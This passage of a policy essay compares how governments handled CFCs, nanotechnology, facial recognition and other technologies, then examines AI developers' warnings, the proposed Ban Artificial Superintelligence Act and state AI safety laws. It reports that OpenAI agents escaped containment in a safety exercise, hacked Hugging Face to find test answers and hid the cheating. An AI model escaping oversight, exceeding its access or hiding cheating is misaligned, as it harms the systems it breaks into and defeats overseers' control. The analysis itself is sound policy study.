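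CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, the largest producer, said that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

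Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and the consumer products company Johnson Wax dropped them in 1975. In March 1978, federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans but left other uses legal, even as solvents in the same cans, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). This targeted rule left part of the hazard unregulated, because CFCs that leak from refrigerators also destroy ozone. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in aerosols.

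In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, but a "hole" in the ozone layer alarmed people in a way that a gradual decline had not. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

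DuPont said it was following the science, which had become much stronger by 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe add a commercial motive. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times as much, but customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. Most customers could afford the higher prices. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a tenfold price increase would add $9, or less than 2%. By 1991, DuPont was urging the government to speed up the phase-out.

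Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production completely and later moved the date for developed countries to 1996. A country could still request an exemption under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative was available. EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* notes that asthma inhalers qualified. Although the phase-out was extremely broad, it was not overbroad, because nearly every use could release CFCs into the air.

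### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of a nanometer, a billionth of a meter, where familiar substances can behave differently. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating nanomachines might escape human control. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research entirely.

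The ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM crops, also raised more ordinary concerns. In *The Big Down* (2003), it complained that no regulator was taking the lead. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that the group wanted to shut down research on molecular manufacturing and halt commercial production of new nanomaterials. In *Size Matters!* (April 2003), the group said that companies were scaling up production although no government rules in Europe or North America seemed to protect workers or consumers.

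A few years after Europe halted GM approvals, some of the same campaigners asked for a moratorium on nanotechnology, but they didn't get one. Jaspers argues that the differences between the two technologies can't fully explain why. He credits European officials with building up expertise early, involving interested groups and regulating gradually, partly because they remembered the dispute over GM crops. In 2004, for example, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended safety testing instead of a moratorium. The EU later required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredient lists.

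An apparent nanotechnology accident didn't change this. In 2006, about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and six went to the hospital. The ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium, but government scientists then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a suitable ordinance in January 2007, and the city manager set up an advisory committee, according to a memo from the Wisconsin Legislature. In 2008, the city's public health department recommended that the council not pass an ordinance yet and that the city gather information on local companies instead.

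Jaspers' explanation that early regulation prevented a backlash against nanomaterials is plausible, but the regulation would look just as successful if no backlash had been coming. He notes that the public seemed largely uninterested. Nanomaterials were also ingredients in many unrelated products, so opponents had no single target like a crop or a power station.

### Facial recognition

In July 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the US government to regulate facial recognition, which Microsoft sold. He worried about biased errors and governments tracking people wherever they went. Of the cases compared here, this is the clearest example of a company warning about its own product.

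There was already evidence of bias. In February 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had reported that commercial systems misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Two weeks after Smith's appeal, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) announced that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

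In December 2018, Microsoft president Brad Smith proposed specific rules for facial recognition, including independent testing, human review of important decisions, and a court order before police could use it to track a particular person in public. San Francisco went further in May 2019 and banned its own departments, including the police, from using the technology. Somerville, Oakland, Cambridge and Boston followed. Most of these bans did not restrict private companies.

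Microsoft's warning probably wasn't the main cause of San Francisco's ban. Civil liberties groups had been campaigning for local control of police surveillance since before 2018, and the ban was part of a wider surveillance ordinance.

Washington State chose a targeted rule in 2020. Its law lets public agencies use facial recognition if they publish reports on it and have people review important decisions. It also usually requires a warrant for ongoing tracking. The bill's sponsor worked for Microsoft, which has its headquarters in the state. The ACLU opposed the bill and wanted a moratorium.

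Some governments later loosened their bans on facial recognition. San Francisco had to amend its ordinance within months because it had accidentally outlawed city-issued iPhones that unlock with the user's face. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 but allowed it for violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose. Virginia banned almost all use by local police in 2021, then a year later allowed systems that were at least 98% accurate in federal tests.

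### The cases side by side

The table compares the three new cases with the earlier ones. The second column covers only people who built the technology, and the third covers rules proposed by anyone who gave a prominent warning. Many of the entries are judgment calls.

| Case | Developers warned? | Specific rule proposed? | Trigger event | Trusted regulator? | Hazard measurable and separable? | Public saw a benefit? | Who decided | Result |
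|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Yes | Yes | News story about a planned laboratory | Partly | Separable, not measured | Little | City council | Short moratorium on riskier work, then a targeted rule |
| Recombinant DNA, Somerville | Scientists had, but the company gave reassurance | Yes, years earlier | Company's plans | No | Separable, not measured | Little | Aldermen | Permit refused |
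| Nuclear power, California | Only three engineers who resigned | Yes, but close to a ban | Browns Ferry fire | No | Disputed | Yes | Legislature | Moratorium on new plants |
| Nuclear power, Austria | No | No | None | Unclear | Disputed | Divided | Voters, then parliament | Moratorium |
| Nuclear power, France | No | No | Accidents abroad | Unclear | Disputed | Yes | National government | No ban |
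| GM crops, EU | No | No | BSE and unlabelled soybeans | No | Yes, crop by crop | Little | Five governments | De facto moratorium |
| GM crops, US | No | No | None | Not especially | Yes, crop by crop | Little | Federal agencies | No ban |
| Cloning, UK | Yes | Yes | Court ruling | Yes | Separable | Yes, possible treatments | Parliament | Narrow ban |
| Solar geoengineering, US states | Yes | No agreed one | Startup's balloons | No | Yes, by quantity | No | Three legislatures | Broad bans |
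| CFCs | No, outside chemists did | Yes | Ozone hole | Partly | Yes | Yes, but there were substitutes | US agencies, then a treaty | Aerosol ban, then a phase-out with exemptions |
| Nanotechnology | No, outsiders did | No | Magic Nano, a false alarm | Partly | Poorly | Some | European regulators | No moratorium |
| Facial recognition, US cities | Yes | Yes | Test on members of Congress | No | Errors yes, surveillance less so | Mixed | City councils | Bans on official use, some later relaxed |

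Six of the twelve cases ended in a halt or a broad ban: Somerville, California, Austria, the EU, the geoengineering states and the facial recognition cities. The other six ended in a targeted rule or no ban, if we count the CFC phase-out as targeted because it restricted named chemicals that all carried the hazard.

France and Austria had similar reactors, Europeans and Americans had the same soybeans, and San Francisco and Washington State had heard the same proposals from Microsoft. In each pair, only one place imposed a ban or halt, so neither the technology nor a shared warning can fully explain the difference.

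### Whether Europe is more cautious than the United States

The contrast over GM crops has led some scholars to look for a general difference between Europe and the United States. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter between 1960 and 1990, and European rules have usually been stricter since.

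He gives three reasons. Public pressure for stricter rules grew in Europe, while Americans became more satisfied with the rules they had. American politicians split along party lines over regulation, but European conservatives often continued to support it. Officials also came to fear different mistakes. American procedures increasingly guarded against rules that turn out to be unnecessary, while a series of regulatory failures made Europeans more worried about missing a real danger.

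*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) objects that Vogel generalizes from famous cases. Its evidence comes from a project described in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005). The researchers compiled 2,878 risks from published lists and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to compare.

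| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| One side stricter throughout (Europe 11, US 9) | 20 |
| US became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five risks followed Vogel's pattern of a complete switch. The average score, weighted by the researchers' confidence in each judgment, rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five. One complete switch moves a risk from −1 to +1, which raises the average of 100 risks by 0.02. The rise was therefore equivalent to three complete switches, or six without the weights.

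The study has weaknesses. It gives a minor workplace hazard the same weight as climate change, and it compares written rules without checking whether anyone enforced them. For 12 of the 33 risks that appear to be regulated equally strictly, the researchers found no information on either side. Vogel replied that he was interested in important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues answered that the five switches are only about 6% of the 80 or so risks that business caused. They also pointed out that the United States became more cautious about tobacco and fine-particle pollution, two of the deadliest risks in either study.

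Wiener and colleagues make the stronger case about regulation in general. But both sides agree that Europe became stricter on GM crops, and Vogel's reasons may well apply there. Those reasons don't show that Europe habitually bans new technology. Britain licensed research cloning soon after the US House voted to make it a crime, and European regulators declined to halt nanotechnology.

*Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) had already tested five broader explanations, including political systems, legal systems and trade protectionism, but none fully explained the pattern. The later work points instead to the crises, officials and institutions involved in each risk.

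### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

The research group AI Impacts has looked for broader lessons in its studies of nuclear power and geoengineering, discussed above. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) considers those two cases alongside human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. All three could have produced enormous benefits, but people pursued them slowly or not at all.

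He concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulation reinforces those norms. Scientists seem to have the most influence early on, when a field is small. After Paul Crutzen's 2006 article on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Korzekwa also describes how a restriction can sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but part of the reason nobody can show this is that opponents have stopped the experiments.

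Regulators' incentives may add to the delay, because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, since American regulators allowed GM crops and Britain's fertility regulator licensed research cloning.

The main weakness of these studies is how AI Impacts chose the cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of concerns about its effects on others. Such examples can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it fails. Korzekwa himself doubts that every case involved a strong temptation, because much of the benefit would have gone to society rather than to whoever paid for the technology.

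### How much twelve cases can show

This comparison has a similar problem, since most of the twelve cases are well known because someone banned the technology or came close. The table also has seven possible predictors. Even if each were only yes or no, they would form 128 combinations (2⁷), and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them.

The cases aren't independent. European officials approached nanotechnology with GM crops in mind. The ETC Group campaigned on GM crops, nanotechnology and geoengineering, and Cambridge and Somerville each dealt with both recombinant DNA and facial recognition. Several predictors also tend to occur together. Britain had a trusted regulator, a clear line to draw and hopes of new treatments, so we can't tell from its cloning law which of these mattered most.

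### Ranking the predictors

The best predictor of whether a case ended in a ban or a targeted rule is whether the deciding body could have administered a narrower rule. Cambridge could add a biohazards committee to a federal scheme, and Britain already had inspectors for embryo research. By contrast, federal law barred California from regulating reactor safety, and Austrian voters could only vote yes or no. On this reading, ten of the twelve cases fit the pattern.

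The geoengineering states and San Francisco don't fit the pattern of bans passing where no regulator could run a narrower rule. Florida and Louisiana already had licensing systems and repealed them. San Francisco's supervisors agreed to review other surveillance tools one at a time in the same ordinance that banned facial recognition. The European halt is also debatable, because the EU had a system for reviewing each crop, though the five governments that blocked approvals did not control it. Legislators who want a narrower rule can sometimes create a regulator to run it, so where no regulator exists, that may be partly because they didn't want a narrower rule.

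A regulator's powers explain the outcome better than public trust in it does. Most Americans in the 1987 survey would have believed an environmental group over a federal agency, but the agencies still let GM crops go ahead. The type of venue doesn't predict the outcome well either. Californian voters rejected tough conditions on nuclear power, while Austrian voters rejected a finished nuclear plant.

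The next factor is how much the people deciding would lose from a ban. The states that banned geoengineering had no active cloud-seeding programs to lose, and European shoppers gained little from GM soy. New Orleans relaxed its facial recognition ban when giving up the technology began to seem like a significant loss. Even a very useful technology can be easy to give up if it has good substitutes, as CFCs did. But this factor does not explain every case. American shoppers gained as little from GM soy as Europeans did, and Austria abandoned a plant it had already paid for.

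A specific proposal seems to make a law narrower when lawmakers have already decided to act. Cambridge borrowed the scientists' containment levels, the first CFC ban covered the aerosols that Molina and Rowland had singled out, and Washington State adopted much of what Microsoft wanted. The main counterexample is San Francisco, which banned official use of facial recognition five months after Microsoft's Brad Smith published his proposals. Somerville could also have copied Cambridge's ordinance, but it refused the permit first.

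Regulators can write a narrow rule when they can measure a hazard and separate it from harmless uses, but that doesn't mean they are likely to. Three states banned both small geoengineering experiments and attempts to cool the planet, even though a weight limit could have distinguished them. Nanomaterials were hard even to define, but no moratorium followed.

Trigger events explain when lawmakers act better than they explain how broad the laws are. The ozone hole helped produce a treaty that later allowed exemptions, while BSE helped produce a halt with no exemptions. Austria stopped its nuclear plant without an accident to prompt it, and France kept building reactors after several accidents abroad.

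Developers' warnings were the weakest predictor of broad bans. Three of the five cases with such a warning ended in a halt or broad ban, compared with three of the seven without one. If Somerville counts as a case without a warning, because the company itself gave only reassurance, the figures become two of four and four of eight, which are equal proportions. If Somerville stays in the first group and the three California engineers count as developers, the figures become four of six and two of six. Because reclassifying one case changes the result so much, these figures can't establish whether warnings cause broad bans.

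Warnings may matter more earlier, by getting lawmakers to consider a technology at all. The table can't show whether this is true, because all twelve cases had already attracted political attention. The ozone case suggests that this effect can be large, since almost nobody was thinking of regulating CFCs before Molina and Rowland spoke up. But their first proposal was to give up hairspray, and they were not developers.

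## AI developers' warnings and the laws proposed after them

Unlike the developers of most of these technologies, the heads of AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers have cited such statements to argue for a ban, most directly when proposing a 2026 US bill against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most kinds of thinking. The AI safety laws that US states have passed are much narrower.

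### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, but all three signed the one-sentence extinction statement that May, as did Bengio and another prominent researcher, Geoffrey Hinton. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the extinction statement to show that senior researchers share the institute's worry. The institute expects a catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In October 2025, a third statement called for a prohibition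 on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak signed it, along with people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the three company heads did not.

The company heads endorsed a description of the danger but did not endorse either of the two requests for a halt, which came mostly from campaigners and from researchers outside the leading companies.

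The first American responses were targeted. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

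### From the July breaches to the September bill

In July 2026, the public learned that more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismantled the team responsible for such ratings.

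On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the companies' own admissions as a main reason for the ban. Sanders said that the heads of the big AI companies openly admit they don't fully understand what they are building and are losing control of it, and he called it irresponsible to let them continue. The release also describes the OpenAI breach, which it says the company took nearly two weeks to discover, and mentions that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar incidents.

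The sponsors also quoted promises the companies had made. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. The bill goes further than these promises because it would impose a pause at once, while each company had promised to stop only under certain conditions. The sponsors nevertheless presented it as a way of holding the companies to their promises.

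After the announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace of frontier development. Sanders and Casar then introduced the bill on September 23. Amodei's essay did not provoke the proposed ban, since the sponsors had announced their plan before he published it, but it may have helped the bill get attention.

Earlier warnings could have had more influence. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to halt data center construction, and its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), lists warnings by Musk and Amodei among the reasons for it. This is unusually direct evidence that lawmakers used developers' warnings. Cambridge had similarly used the Asilomar containment levels, but that classification made its law narrower, while the warnings Sanders used describe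 how bad things could get and don't help define a law's limits.

It is harder to say whether Sanders would have acted without the warnings. In June 2026, he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a sovereign wealth fund (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The September press release repeatedly calls the companies' leaders "oligarchs". Like Alfred Vellucci with Harvard, Sanders was already in conflict with these companies over their wealth and power, and their warnings gave him a strong additional argument.

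Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. People with this view would not see a ban as a sign that their warnings had backfired.

### What the bill would prohibit

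The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) combines permanent bans, a moratorium and a licensing system, each covering a different set of AI systems.

The first permanent ban is on superintelligence. A system would qualify if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

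This is narrower than what the sponsors first announced. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. The summary's definition could therefore have covered Astra, which had just gone on sale.

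Even the narrower definition depends on which humans a system has to beat. Suppose a model does better than an average adult on 80 of 100 tasks, but better than the best specialist on only 30. It would be banned as superintelligent if compared with the average adult, but not if compared with specialists. The choice of tasks also matters, since a developer could favor a list on which its model does badly.

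The moratorium covers "advanced" AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take about a month:

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much computing. The pause would therefore cover systems no more powerful than ones the public has used for years, as well as new frontier models.

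The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is clearer than Kenya's requirement that someone show GM food to be safe, but AI developers could do nothing to satisfy it, just as utilities in California could not make the federal government find a place for nuclear waste. A president who disliked AI or the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it was running by the following March, but most of its staff came from 22 existing agencies, and an AI department would have far fewer existing staff to draw on.

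After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On its own, this licensing system would be a strict form of case-by-case review.

### The "precursor" traits

The broadest part of the bill is the second permanent ban, which covers any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include the capacity to:

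- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

A system with any one of these traits would be banned. Del Schlangen points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. A university could therefore break the law by keeping a copy of a freely downloadable model on its servers, even if it never ran the model.

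The traits also differ in how closely they relate to the danger. Few people would object to a rule against AI that helps design biological weapons, but a rule against AI that can deceive humans could, read literally, cover a program that bluffs at poker. The phrase "could lead to" doesn't narrow this much, because the ability to write code or do mathematics could also lead to superintelligence. If courts treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, developers would find it very hard to know what was legal.

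Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compared this to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and also promised a "corporate death penalty." Schlangen objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and developers often can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. An engineer who knew that a new model might be good at AI research could arguably be reckless just by starting to train it.

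### Whether models in use today can automate AI research

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories are already developing. As evidence, he cites a September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

The best outside evidence he cites comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in research and development.

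This gives a rough idea of how much AI was helping. Suppose models used to improve by 1 unit a month and now improve by 2. If AI accounts for between half and all of the additional unit, the models would improve by 1 to 1.5 units a month without it, so AI has raised the pace by 33% to 100%. This estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether such a speedup is "great", but notes that the bill does not require automation to be great.

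The answer depends more on what "the process" of research means. If it means the whole process, from choosing the questions to training the next model, today's models probably don't qualify, because people still direct the work. If automating any substantial part is enough, they clearly do, and much older software that adjusts a model's settings without human help arguably does too. The sponsors' press release would not settle the matter, because American courts don't have to accept one as a guide to what a law means. But a company whose staff risked 20 years in prison would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

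### The case for banning precursors

The sponsors want to act this early because nobody may be able to act later. Casar wants Congress to ban systems "too powerful to control", and by definition a regulator couldn't correct a mistake involving such a system. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the ControlAI post, likewise wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In the earlier example of 100 projects, reviewers had to catch a larger share of the hazardous ones as the harm from each grew. If the harm is human extinction, they would need to catch almost all of them. Developers admit that they don't fully understand their own systems, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could catch that many.

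This argument works well for superintelligence itself. If nobody knows how to control superintelligent systems, all of them pose the hazard, so a ban on building them isn't overbroad.

The case for a ban is weaker for the precursors. Developers already use AI to speed up research, so far without causing a catastrophe, and banning every system that can do this would stop much harmless work. The ban could still be justified if no narrower rule were workable, but the bill itself contains one. The department would examine companies' plans before they developed advanced AI, monitor systems during development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. It would hardly need the blanket ban on precursors if it could do these things well, and there would be little reason to trust the charters it issued if it could not.

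The July breaches support the sponsors on a more limited point, that companies can't always contain the systems they are testing. Casar also argued that no other industry leaves companies to make voluntary commitments based on how much risk they are willing to accept. Both points support mandatory containment standards, but they don't show that a system has to be illegal because it can help with research.

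### Objections to the ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause lasting several years might be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that only the United States would adopt. He calls it too broad and says it gives hypothetical dangers too much attention and current ones too little. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI against people, and that this difficulty would let authoritarians manipulate the rules.

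Marcus wrote on September 3, before the bill's text came out, so some of his criticism concerns the wider definition. His main objection also applies to the final bill. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let companies build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority that they could align, control and oversee them. Companies could continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier.

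For years, Aguirre's wording might in practice stop the same projects as a ban, because nobody may be able to meet the standard. But companies would have a reason to fund research into meeting it. Under S.5493, a company that discovered how to control superintelligence would still need Congress to change the law. Waiting would therefore have less option value under the bill.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank funded partly by technology companies, objects to the whole idea of a ban. Its president, Daniel Castro, says in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. Castro is right that the benefits are already tangible, and a ban would sacrifice some of them even if it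 prevented something worse. But he doesn't mention the July breaches, which make the risk of losing control of AI somewhat less speculative. Breaking into a company's systems is very far from threatening humanity, though.

Castro and Marcus both worry that the United States would fall behind other countries. Suppose American companies would build superintelligence in five years and Chinese companies in seven. A ban that only the United States obeyed would delay superintelligence by two years and change who built it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people would do with the two years and on how much more dangerous, if at all, a Chinese system would be. The bill partly addresses this concern, since it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the American ban would not wait for an agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people in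 the industry opposed a mandatory pause without one.

### Casar's proposal on recursive self-improvement

In early November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He later said on an NPR podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority for the next Congress, and that some Republicans might support it.

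For frontier laboratories, this might be hardly any narrower than a ban on superintelligence and six precursors, though it sounds much narrower. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If he reused the precursor about automating AI research, the new bill would drop the other five but could still cover the research assistants that these laboratories use every day.

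Drafters could instead focus on who makes the decisions. A researcher who asks a model to write and test code remains in charge of the research. People fear a loop in which a model designs its successor, trains it and puts it to work on the next one without anyone's approval. A targeted rule could prohibit companies from starting a large training run or giving a new model access to their systems until a named person has reviewed and approved the design.

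Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can see that a large data center is running but not whether the person signing the forms understands them. As models do more of the work, human approval could become a formality. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument for simple prohibitions is somewhat persuasive here, but the broader ban would be hard to enforce for much the same reason, since outsiders can't easily see whether a laboratory is using AI in its research.

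### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's requirements apply from January 1, 2027.

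| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a similar plan |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
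| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few named dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

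Neither law bans building or selling a particular kind of AI. Their 10²⁶ threshold is ten times the one for the pause in S.5493, so they don't apply to many systems that the pause would stop. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a model trained with less computing power could be just as dangerous, also applies to these laws.

SB 53 may be too narrow to cover the kind of incident that helped produce the federal bill. For most categories of incident, a company has to report only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk has led to harm. Agents that hack a company to find test answers don't injure anyone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behavior and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach at Hugging Face occurred during a safety exercise,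 so it isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report it to the state.

Developers and researchers had a visible effect on SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in a 2025 report they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The law includes all three. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. As with recombinant DNA and CFCs, a specific proposal probably helped make the law narrower. But a disclosure law is also much easier to pass than a ban, and companies have less reason to fight it.

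Legislators were already treating frontier models as a separate subject. A California Assembly committee paper distinguishes them from simpler systems that help make decisions such as hiring and can repeat past discrimination. With that distinction, the state could write a law about catastrophic risk without applying it to every company that uses software to sort job applications.

### Dismissing the warnings

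A government can also respond to the warnings by doing very little. In September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He called AI a race that the United States was winning, and said whoever won superintelligence would win overall. According to Fortune, his resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

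Trump treated AI's potential to become extremely powerful as a reason to pursue it. Developers who say that their technology could overpower humanity may therefore unintentionally persuade some leaders to build it before a rival does.

Other people dismiss the warnings because of who gives them. Axios mentions critics who see talk of doom as another form of industry hype. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favor it. The listener in the earlier example had a similar suspicion. This suspicion is a weaker reply to Bengio and Hinton, who don't run AI companies, or to breaches that companies had good reasons to keep quiet.

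In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By contrast, in September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

### What is law and what is only a proposal

As of early December 2026, the only measures discussed here that legislatures have enacted are the state laws. No federal law requires companies to evaluate a model's risks before releasing it, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* points out. The federal proposals vary widely in strictness:

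- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act remains a bill. Fortune gave it long odds in the current, Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, declined to endorse it and asked for a more measured approach.
- A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let companies deploy advanced AI only if they took part in a federal testing program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
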